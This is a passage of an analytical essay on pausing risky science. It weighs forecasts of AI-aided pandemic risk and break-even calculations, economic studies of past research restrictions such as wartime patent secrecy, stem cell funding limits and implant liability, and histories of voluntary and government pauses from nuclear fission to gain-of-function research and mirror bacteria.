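The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

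The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so newer ones may help more. AI already makes a large difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with little training in biology match or outperform experts on such tasks. Forecasters have therefore expected AI to do well in tests later than it did, and have too readily assumed that novices can put its advice into practice. Clancy's preference for superforecasters looks sound on what novices can do with AI's advice, but doubtful on how AI performs in tests.

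### What an earlier arrival of AI does to the result

The 2% yearly chance that the world changes beyond prediction is probably the most outdated assumption. Most of it comes from an estimated 27.5% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The next table shows the break-even risk recalculated for higher yearly chances, using the paper's simpler model and keeping everything else the same.

| Yearly chance of radical change | Chance that none has happened when the benefits arrive | Break-even value of *d* |
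|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 0.155% |
| 3% | 11% | 0.064% |
| 4% | 5% | 0.029% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.014% |

A higher chance of radical change strengthens the case for a pause, because the danger from this year's science begins in 15 years, while the benefits take 74 years to arrive, by which time AI may have made them irrelevant. If the chance of such change is 4% a year, the break-even risk is already below the experts' 0.0385%, so on their forecasts a pause would be worthwhile even without counting extinction. On the superforecasters' forecasts, science is still worth continuing even if the chance is 5% a year.

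This is a numerical version of the argument from a short dangerous period. It depends on AI not speeding up the spread of benefits. If benefits arrived after 20 years instead of 74, the break-even risk at a 5% yearly chance would return to about 0.15%.

Rapid progress on AI tests also does not establish that the annual chance of radical change is 5%, which would imply a 64% chance within 20 years. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. If the danger comes from AI making old discoveries easier to use, a pause in basic biology would not postpone it.

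### What forecasts of unprecedented events can show

Forecasts can show which disagreements affect a decision. In Clancy's original model, the conclusion depends on the dispute about extinction but not on the one about ordinary pandemic deaths. Forecasts made under different conditions can also show what evidence would change people's minds, as in the laboratory trial.

These forecasts are less useful for predicting the effect of a policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts gave a 2% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. They wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. This somewhat supports the view that faster change is more dangerous, but a world where technical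 obstacles slow AI may differ from one where governments delay it.

Median forecasts can also hide the few high estimates that matter most to expected losses. If nine people put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and a tenth person puts it at 5%, the median is 0.01% but the average is 0.51%. An estimate of expected losses that gives each person equal weight should use the average. Clancy uses medians, which may understate the danger if a few of the pessimists are well informed.

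The smallest probabilities are also the least stable. Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 fell from 0.1% before the tournament to 0.01% after it, while the experts' stayed at 1%. To justify a pause, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years of present wellbeing if the probability is 0.01%, but only about 1,900 if it is 0.1%. This tenfold change in the threshold comes from a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can check.

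More forecasts may not settle such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers do not yet know how well they do on less conventional ones. Waiting to see how often major epidemics occur would also be slow. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so such a decade would barely help to tell the two risks apart.

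## What past restrictions slowed and what they cost

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe, but economists have measured some of the effects when governments and courts held back research in the past. They have studied secrecy orders on wartime inventions, limits on US funding for stem cell research, and lawsuits that deterred suppliers of medical implants. Research in the affected field slowed each time. Whether this delayed the technology itself depends on whether researchers stopped, changed projects or moved abroad, and on whether others took over their work.

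### Comparing with an unrestricted field

All these studies compare a restricted group with a similar one that faced little or no restriction, before and after the rule changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Suppose two fields each publish 100 papers a year. After a government restricts the first field, that field publishes 80 papers a year and the other publishes 110. The first field would presumably have grown to 110 as well, so the restriction cut its output by 27%.

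Comparing a restricted field with an unrestricted one can mislead if researchers move between them. Suppose each field publishes 100 papers a year, and researchers who write 20 of those papers leave the restricted field for the other. The restricted field then publishes 80 and the other 120. The comparison shows a fall of a third, although the restricted field's output fell by only a fifth and total output did not change. The same problem arises when researchers move between countries.

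### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress let the Patent Office suspend patent applications and order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during the war, on about one in 25 applications, including some for radar and synthetic rubber. Inventors could offer a secret invention to the government, but they could not appeal the order and could face two years in prison for disclosing the invention. In November 1945 the office cancelled almost all the orders at once.

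*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies what happened to the firms and to later inventions. It first compares firms that had many of their wartime patent applications in a field made secret with firms that had few. The table shows how the chance of patenting in that field changed from the early 1930s, in percentage points, for a firm with all its applications secret relative to one with almost none.

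| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With government research contracts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before the war | −67 | −65 | −40 |

The law also barred inventors from filing foreign patents without permission, so firms could not easily avoid the orders by moving abroad. Many firms switched to other fields. Some stopped patenting altogether, especially small firms that had worked in only one field. Gross doubts that these firms kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, because large firms could do that more easily and the effects are strongest among small ones. Moving staff and equipment back from other work was expensive, which may be why orders that lasted five years at most still affected firms fifteen years after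 the war.

Another possible explanation is that firms with many secret inventions were making things only an army needed, and lost their customers when the war ended. The results for government contractors count against this, because those firms worked most closely with the military yet stayed in their fields. But the government might have kept buying from them after the war, so the evidence does not rule out this explanation.

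The second comparison uses the fact that the secrecy orders all ended together. Secrecy therefore added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent if an inventor applied in 1940, but almost nothing if the inventor applied in 1945. If secrecy holds back later inventors, secret patents from 1940 should be less likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1945. Among firms without government contracts, the secret patents from 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after allowing for differences between ordinary patents of the same type and year. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open show no such pattern. Contractors' patents don't either, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

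Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later. After that, the gap fades. Secrecy therefore seems to have held back follow-on work on these technologies for a few years without ending whole lines of invention. DuPont's product catalogues show a similar delay. Chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost entirely absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms.

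The orders also did what the government wanted. New words from the titles of secret patents suddenly became more common in books and other patents in 1945, while new words from patents left open had no similar jump in books.

US patents began listing citations only in 1947, so the study misses any follow-on inventions patented before then. It also cannot show how much the secrecy orders slowed American technology as a whole. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so other inventors may have made up for much of the lost progress.

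### Federal money for embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtained them by destroying human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Few of these were useful for treating patients, because most had been in contact with mouse cells. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

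*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counts the papers that built on 16 early articles in the field and compares the totals for US and foreign authors. Its main comparison field is RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also began growing quickly in 1998 but faced no new restriction. The paper repeats the calculation with ordinary articles from the same journals and with research on adult and animal stem cells.

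| Comparison field | Fall in US work, 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Ordinary articles in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Other stem cell research | Not significant | 36% | None |

In the main comparison, the gap was widest in 2003, when US output was 60% below the expected level. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The yearly gaps from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.8 years of expected US work. The United States produced about a third of the world's papers on these cells, so the loss was at most about one year of the world's work, and less if foreign laboratories did some of the lost work.

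Researchers with money and connections kept up best. The top 25 US universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Other researchers cut back, including Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells and said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that researchers who wanted to do privately funded work had to raise money and set up a separate laboratory with new staff and equipment.

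A policy announced in August 2001 can hardly explain that year's 51% fall, because a paper usually appears six months to a year after the project starts. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists no longer knew what the government would fund. That is plausible, but it means the study measures the effect of uncertainty as well as the effect of the rule.

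The smaller fall relative to other stem cell research is also hard to explain. Furman and colleagues give this comparison less weight because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds of work. But switching would have raised US output in other stem cell research and made the gap look larger. The smaller gap suggests that US stem cell research in general was falling behind. The policy might have caused this too, since many laboratories used both kinds of cell, but there could be another cause.

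### Whether the work moved

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), however, find in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of US research. Of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, US scientists contributed 34%, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since both find an early lag followed by a recovery. Vakili and colleagues count only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after the first major study in November 1998, so even a deep fall in those years would hardly affect a total that runs to 2010. The whole decade is more useful for judging whether the United States lost its lead, while the early years matter more for judging how long the delay lasted.

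Much of the work moved to places with more money or looser rules. State governments provided $250 million for it in 2007 alone. From about that year, output rose quickly in the states that had funded it early and fell in those that never did. California and Massachusetts together ended up with 42% of US papers. But state grants cannot explain the start of the recovery, because the first did not arrive until December 2005.

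US scientists also chose foreign partners based on the rules in those partners' countries. In embryonic stem cell research, they worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the comparison fields. The creation of new cell lines, which the federal government refused to fund, fell in the United States and rose in permissive countries. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance gave them a chance to distinguish themselves.

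Countries with tighter rules fell much further behind than the United States did. Ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as restrictive, including Germany, Japan and France, produced 28% of papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010 but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Permissive countries produced 43% of papers on other stem cells and 54% of those on embryonic ones. Legal limits seem to have held back research within a country far more than a limit on one source of funding did, but other countries continued the research.

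This evidence does not show how much the technology was delayed worldwide. Furman and colleagues find no significant change in the field's worldwide output in 2002–03 relative to RNA interference research, but the margin of error is so wide that output could have fallen by 40% or doubled.

### Implant makers lose their suppliers

Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to fail. Many patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants at about the same time. Implants were a tiny market for these companies, so a growing number stopped selling materials to implant makers of any kind, including those with no history of failures.

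Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compare patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They leave out jaw and breast implants so that the result reflects the loss of suppliers more than the scandals over those products. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. (Gans gives 35%, citing the version published in 2022.) The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to sell new implants also fell relative to other devices, so the decline was not just a change in patenting habits.

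Galasso and Luo compare US implant makers with foreign ones to test whether firms cut back because they lost access to materials, or because patients wanted fewer implants after the failures or the firms feared being sued themselves. Foreign firms faced similar worries but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. US firms cut back more, which supports the supply explanation. But foreign firms may also have taken over some of the abandoned projects, in which case the world lost less than the US figures suggest.

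Few firms seem to have moved their researchers from implants to other devices. Most of the missing work was not done at all, at least in the United States. The suppliers still invented as many new polymers as before, because most of their customers were in other industries.

In 1998 Congress protected companies from these lawsuits if they only supplied materials. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, but it did not rise above its usual level. Galasso and Luo conclude that investment was not merely postponed. For the technology, however, returning to the usual pace without catching up could mean a lasting delay. If patenting had stayed 36% below normal from 1990 to 2002, for example, the field would have ended up more than four years behind.

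Liability does not always have this effect. Two earlier studies found that greater liability was associated with more research and more patents, probably because it rewards firms for making safer products. The implant case was unusual because the burden fell on suppliers that had little to gain by staying in the market.

Lawsuits against the makers have more limited effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same type. The lawsuits delayed the release of devices but not research: patenting did not slow, and device applications recovered soon after the case ended. Devices that firms introduced during or after a lawsuit were safer, with fewer reports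 of deaths and injuries.

### Golden Rice in India

One study tries to measure what people lost by going without a technology, which counts of missing patents and papers do not show. It concerns Golden Rice, which scientists genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimate that India lost about 1.4 million life years over a decade because it had not approved the rice.

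They use an option model like the worked case in the first section, but work backwards from the delay. They calculate that the Indian government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year for the delay to make sense, and they treat this figure as a measure of the opponents' influence. The figure does not measure any harm from the rice, and it assumes that the government was weighing costs against benefits, when it may have been slow for other reasons.

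The estimate of lost life years depends on when farmers could have started growing Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as available from the early 2000s. But the first version, published in 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a version with much more followed only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the rice for farmers, reported that its trial crops yielded less than the local varieties farmers preferred. Approval would not have helped anyone until breeders solved that problem.

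The estimate also depends on how many people would have eaten the rice. Its yellow colour might have put families off, and those most at risk might not have been able to buy it. The next table shows how the estimate changes under less favourable assumptions. Its figures are illustrative and spread the loss evenly over the decade.

| Assumption | Life years lost in ten years |
|---|---|
| Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate | 1.4 million |
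| Suitable seed is ready only for the last five years | 700,000 |
| Half as many people also eat the rice as the estimate assumes | 350,000 |
| Other new vitamin A programmes would also have helped half of those people | 175,000 |

The last row is the hardest to judge. India has given vitamin A capsules to young children since 1970, and a larger programme could have helped many of the same families. But an alternative reduces the harm from delay only if someone would have carried it out. If India would not have expanded the programme whether or not the rice was delayed, children who did not get capsules still lost any benefit the rice would have given them.

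Even 175,000 life years, an eighth of the original estimate, would be a serious loss. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from questions about farming and family diets that have nothing to do with regulation. Delaying approval does little harm until a product is ready, but much more after that.

### Putting a price on missing research

Galasso and Luo value the lost implant devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They present this as a rough estimate and do not subtract any benefit from fewer failed implants. If a year of life is worth $250,000, the figure Jones uses for the average American, avoided failures would have had to save about 16,400 years of life annually to offset the loss. That seems like a lot for a change that mostly affected implants with no known defect, but nobody has measured how many years of life it saved.

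When research isn't done, society usually loses more than the firms that would have done it, because other people build on the results. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, review estimates that put society's return on research at 20% a year or more, and at least twice the return to the firm. On those figures, abandoning a $1 million project would cost society at least $200,000 a year, and at most half of that loss would fall on the firm.

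The loss is much smaller if the researchers find other useful work. If they move to a project that returns 15% a year to society, the restriction costs $50,000 a year instead of $200,000. The cost of a delay, like its length, therefore depends on what happens to the work after the restriction. When researchers stop, as many implant makers seem to have done, society loses the whole return. When they switch, as many firms did under the secrecy orders, it loses only the difference between the two projects' returns. If foreign laboratories take over, patients may lose very little, although the country that imposed the restriction loses its lead.

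### Harms that never happened

Patents, papers and new products are numerous, so a fall of a third is easy to detect. A catastrophe that a restriction prevented leaves no such record. Suppose a restriction costs $4.1 billion a year, as in the implant case, and halves the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves $10 billion a year on average, more than twice its cost. But the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for 20 years is 98% with the restriction and 96% without it, so an economist looking back would most likely find $82 billion in costs and no visible benefit.

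Comparing countries that banned the research with countries that allowed it doesn't help either when the harm would spread to everyone. An engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory in one country would soon reach the others, including those that had banned the research. The comparison works for stem cell papers because a US rule mainly affects American scientists.

Researchers can measure averted harm when the harm is common. Patients report enough injuries from medical devices for Galasso and Luo to show that devices became safer after lawsuits. Sometimes researchers can also measure a step that leads to the harm. Gross shows that secrecy orders kept new technical terms out of public view, but does not show that Germany or Japan would have used the inventions if they had read about them. Shortening the war by even a day might have outweighed the loss of all the missing follow-on patents,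 but researchers could not tell from patent records whether secrecy did so.

These studies also cover an unusual set of restrictions, most of which lasted five to ten years before being lifted. A difference-in-differences design needs a sudden change. A rule that tightens slowly, or that every country adopts at once, leaves no good comparison. Yet worldwide rules are the most likely to delay a technology rather than move it to another country.

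These studies cover most of the harms of delay but hardly any of its benefits. We still can't assume the benefits were large, because a restriction that prevented nothing would leave the same record as one that narrowly prevented a disaster. Evidence about averted catastrophes has to come from forecasts or from what scientists later learn about how great the danger was, as they did after some of the moratoria in biology.

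## Cases of deliberate delay in physics and biology

Scientists have held back their own work several times because they feared how others might use it or what might escape from a laboratory. Physicists did this with nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, and biologists did it with recombinant DNA in 1974, with bird flu in 2012 and with mirror bacteria from 2024. Histories of these episodes record why people agreed or refused to stop and, in some cases, how dangerous the work turned out to be. They cannot measure the effect of a delay the way statistical studies try to.

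### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might provide power or cause an enormous explosion. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and found secrecy in science alien.

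Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Szilard recalled in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while he himself took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission, to say he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

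The cable finally went to Paris on 31 March. It proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to record who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted it would work.

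Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. An inaccurate American press release had also made it look as if the secret was already out. On 22 April his team published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and it prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

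The campaign had delayed Columbia's papers by a few weeks. It might have achieved much more, since only the Paris and Columbia teams were doing this kind of experiment, according to Weart. Joliot-Curie assumed that physicists everywhere were working on the question and that others would soon do the same work if he held back. He was probably wrong about the next few months, though German physicists had the skill to make the measurement once they thought of trying.

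### The graphite measurement

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, reports that publication continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that their authors withheld. In one of these, finished in February 1940, Szilard calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. In Europe, the war had already ended what the French physicist Lew Kowarski called "a kind of collaboration by publication" (quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*).

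A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs so few that graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep the result secret. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that reactors could produce what we now call plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

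In June two physicists at Berkeley published a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised authors that the committee would eventually publish their papers with the original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

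This secrecy delayed the release of results but not the development of the bomb, since the physicists who withheld their papers kept working. It also kept useful facts from allies. French scientists had committed to deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water, and British scientists followed them and thought carbon was an unlikely choice. Szilard recognised that secrecy also harmed young physicists who needed publications to make their names, and suggested paying them extra.

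Weart argues that withholding the carbon figure may have changed the course of the war. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. If Fermi and Anderson had published their figure, the Germans might have noticed the mistake.

Other historians, including Mark Walker, doubt that the figure mattered so much. Some German scientists realised in 1941 that impurities in the graphite could explain the poor result. But very pure graphite was expensive, and a plant in occupied Norway already made heavy water. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. An American paper on carbon might have removed one obstacle to the German project, but the project would still have lacked factories and money.

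### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique and were among those with the most to lose from a pause.

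The pause lasted seven months, until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and nobody would do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the research it funded. Some experiments therefore waited much longer than seven months, until laboratories had the right facilities and NIH had approved the weakened bacteria.

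Scientists learned little about the danger during the pause. The reassuring evidence came later, mostly from work under the new rules. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA it carried. Experiments published in 1979 showed that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt. The pause gave scientists time to agree on precautions that made it safer to learn about the danger through experiments.

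No laboratory is known to have broken the pause, but compliance with the later rules was less complete. In 1977, for example, scientists in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet approved. The Soviet Union was a more serious exception. In the same years, it was setting up a secret weapons programme whose aims included making bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which the 1974 letter had asked scientists not to do. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

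The rules did slow some medical research. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the rules required stricter containment than it had at home. Scientists working with the company Genentech faced lighter rules because they built their gene chemically, and they were the first to make human insulin in bacteria. US regulators approved the insulin in 1982. Most patients could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, so a delay of a year or two did far less harm than it would have if there were no other treatment.

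The guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years, with many revisions, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them. The new policy would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The present guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, and the draft would add natural agents that cause human disease, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). Oversight would then depend more on how dangerous an organism is and less on how scientists made it.

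### The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had engineered a version that spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. NIH had funded both studies, which were meant to find out how easily the virus could become a greater threat naturally. *Dangerous Science* (Rozell 2020) cites estimates of the true death rate that range from 1% to 60%. The 1918 flu pandemic killed 2% to 5% of those infected.

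US officials asked an advisory board on biosecurity whether *Science* and *Nature* should print the two papers. The board recommended leaving out the details that others would need to repeat the experiments, the first time it had recommended restricting a publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence under a law against the spread of weapons, and granted it within days.

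In February 2012 a panel at the World Health Organization recommended publishing both papers in full. The next month the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously in favor of a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 in favor of the other. Critics thought the board had given in to pressure from scientists. Both papers appeared that year, after a delay of about six months.

Researchers paused the experiments themselves for longer. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause in work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, which they extended to a year while governments worked on rules. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the framework that the US health department issued in February 2013. Its seven conditions included a search for safer ways to answer the same question and proof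 that the virus could also arise naturally. Epstein considers the last of these the most important. If a virus would never exist outside a laboratory, research that creates it produces the danger it is supposed to guard against.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. These incidents showed that even leading laboratories made mistakes, though none involved engineered pandemic viruses. That October the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work.

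The government used the pause to hold two public symposia, commission an analysis of risks and benefits, and ask the biosecurity board for new recommendations. The board delivered these in May 2016, but the health department did not adopt its final rules until December 2017, so half of the 38-month pause came after the main advice. The formal analysis did not end the dispute. Rozell argues that such analyses rest on value judgements, and that there is no accepted way to put a value on research. He thinks they are more useful for designing safer experiments than for deciding whether to allow dangerous ones.

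The pause seems to have directly affected only a small number of projects. NIH's director said in 2017 that it had at first stopped 21, and that ten of these later received exceptions. Under the rules that replaced the pause, the health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Nobody has measured how much medical knowledge was lost because of the delay.

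Much more of this research may have escaped review. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein discusses, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, in which case the policy restricted very little because there was little to restrict, or the rules missed most of the research, in which case its benefits and dangers continued much as before.

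The pause also applied only to research funded by the US government, and it was unclear which funded projects it covered. NIH decided that it did not cover a project NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, although the researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH told them to stop and report back if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH says the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or in a market.

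### The present US rules

On 5 May 2025, an executive order prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended the rest. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky research.

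The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, lists seven outcomes that count as dangerous if they could seriously harm society. They include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct agent. The table sets out the policy's main rules.

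| Type of research | Position under the policy |
|---|---|
| Work that aims at one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it | No federal funding |
| Work that could potentially produce one | Federal funding only after an independent board has reviewed it |
| Work in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or individuals of concern | No federal funding |
| Other risky work abroad | Federal funding only after a check on local oversight |
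| Purely computational work | Allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or individual of concern |
| Work at institutions that receive no federal funding | Encouraged to follow equivalent procedures |

Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would require a new law. The prohibition is also less clear than it looks, because a footnote says that officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its dangers. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing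 News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

The new policy did not end the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps research that the agency identified as potentially dangerous on hold until it issues its own instructions. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue them. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still described the work as paused, a year and a half after the suspension began.

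### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some could also grow without mirror-image food, because they would need only light and simple nutrients that have no left or right form.

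Nobody has tried to build a mirror bacterium. In December 2024 an international group of scientists, several of whom had hoped to create one, warned in *Science* that nobody should, given what we know now. They published a 300-page technical report alongside the article. IFLScience's *Synthetically Made Mirror Bacteria Could Pose A Huge Risk To Multicellular Life* reports that they thought building one might become possible in more than a decade.

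According to slides from the US National Academies, the group wanted scientists to keep developing drugs from mirror molecules and to study the risks openly, but not to work towards a living mirror cell. It also suggested considering rules for the technologies that would lead to one.

The Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies have since held meetings about the warning. Several US funders say they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Participants at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar signed an appeal against creating it. The main British public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes the government will not fund.

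Delaying the creation of mirror bacteria gives up relatively little. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that these bacteria could produce large quantities of mirror-image drugs, which are attractive because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already make smaller mirror molecules without living cells, though large ones are difficult and expensive to make.

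Scientists disagree more about how far short of a living cell research should stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make large mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Some scientists thought the warning itself was premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. The analogy is a stronger argument against limiting basic tools such as the ribosome than against banning only the mirror bacterium itself, since society could recover from cybercrime but might not recover from a bacterium that spread through soil and crops.

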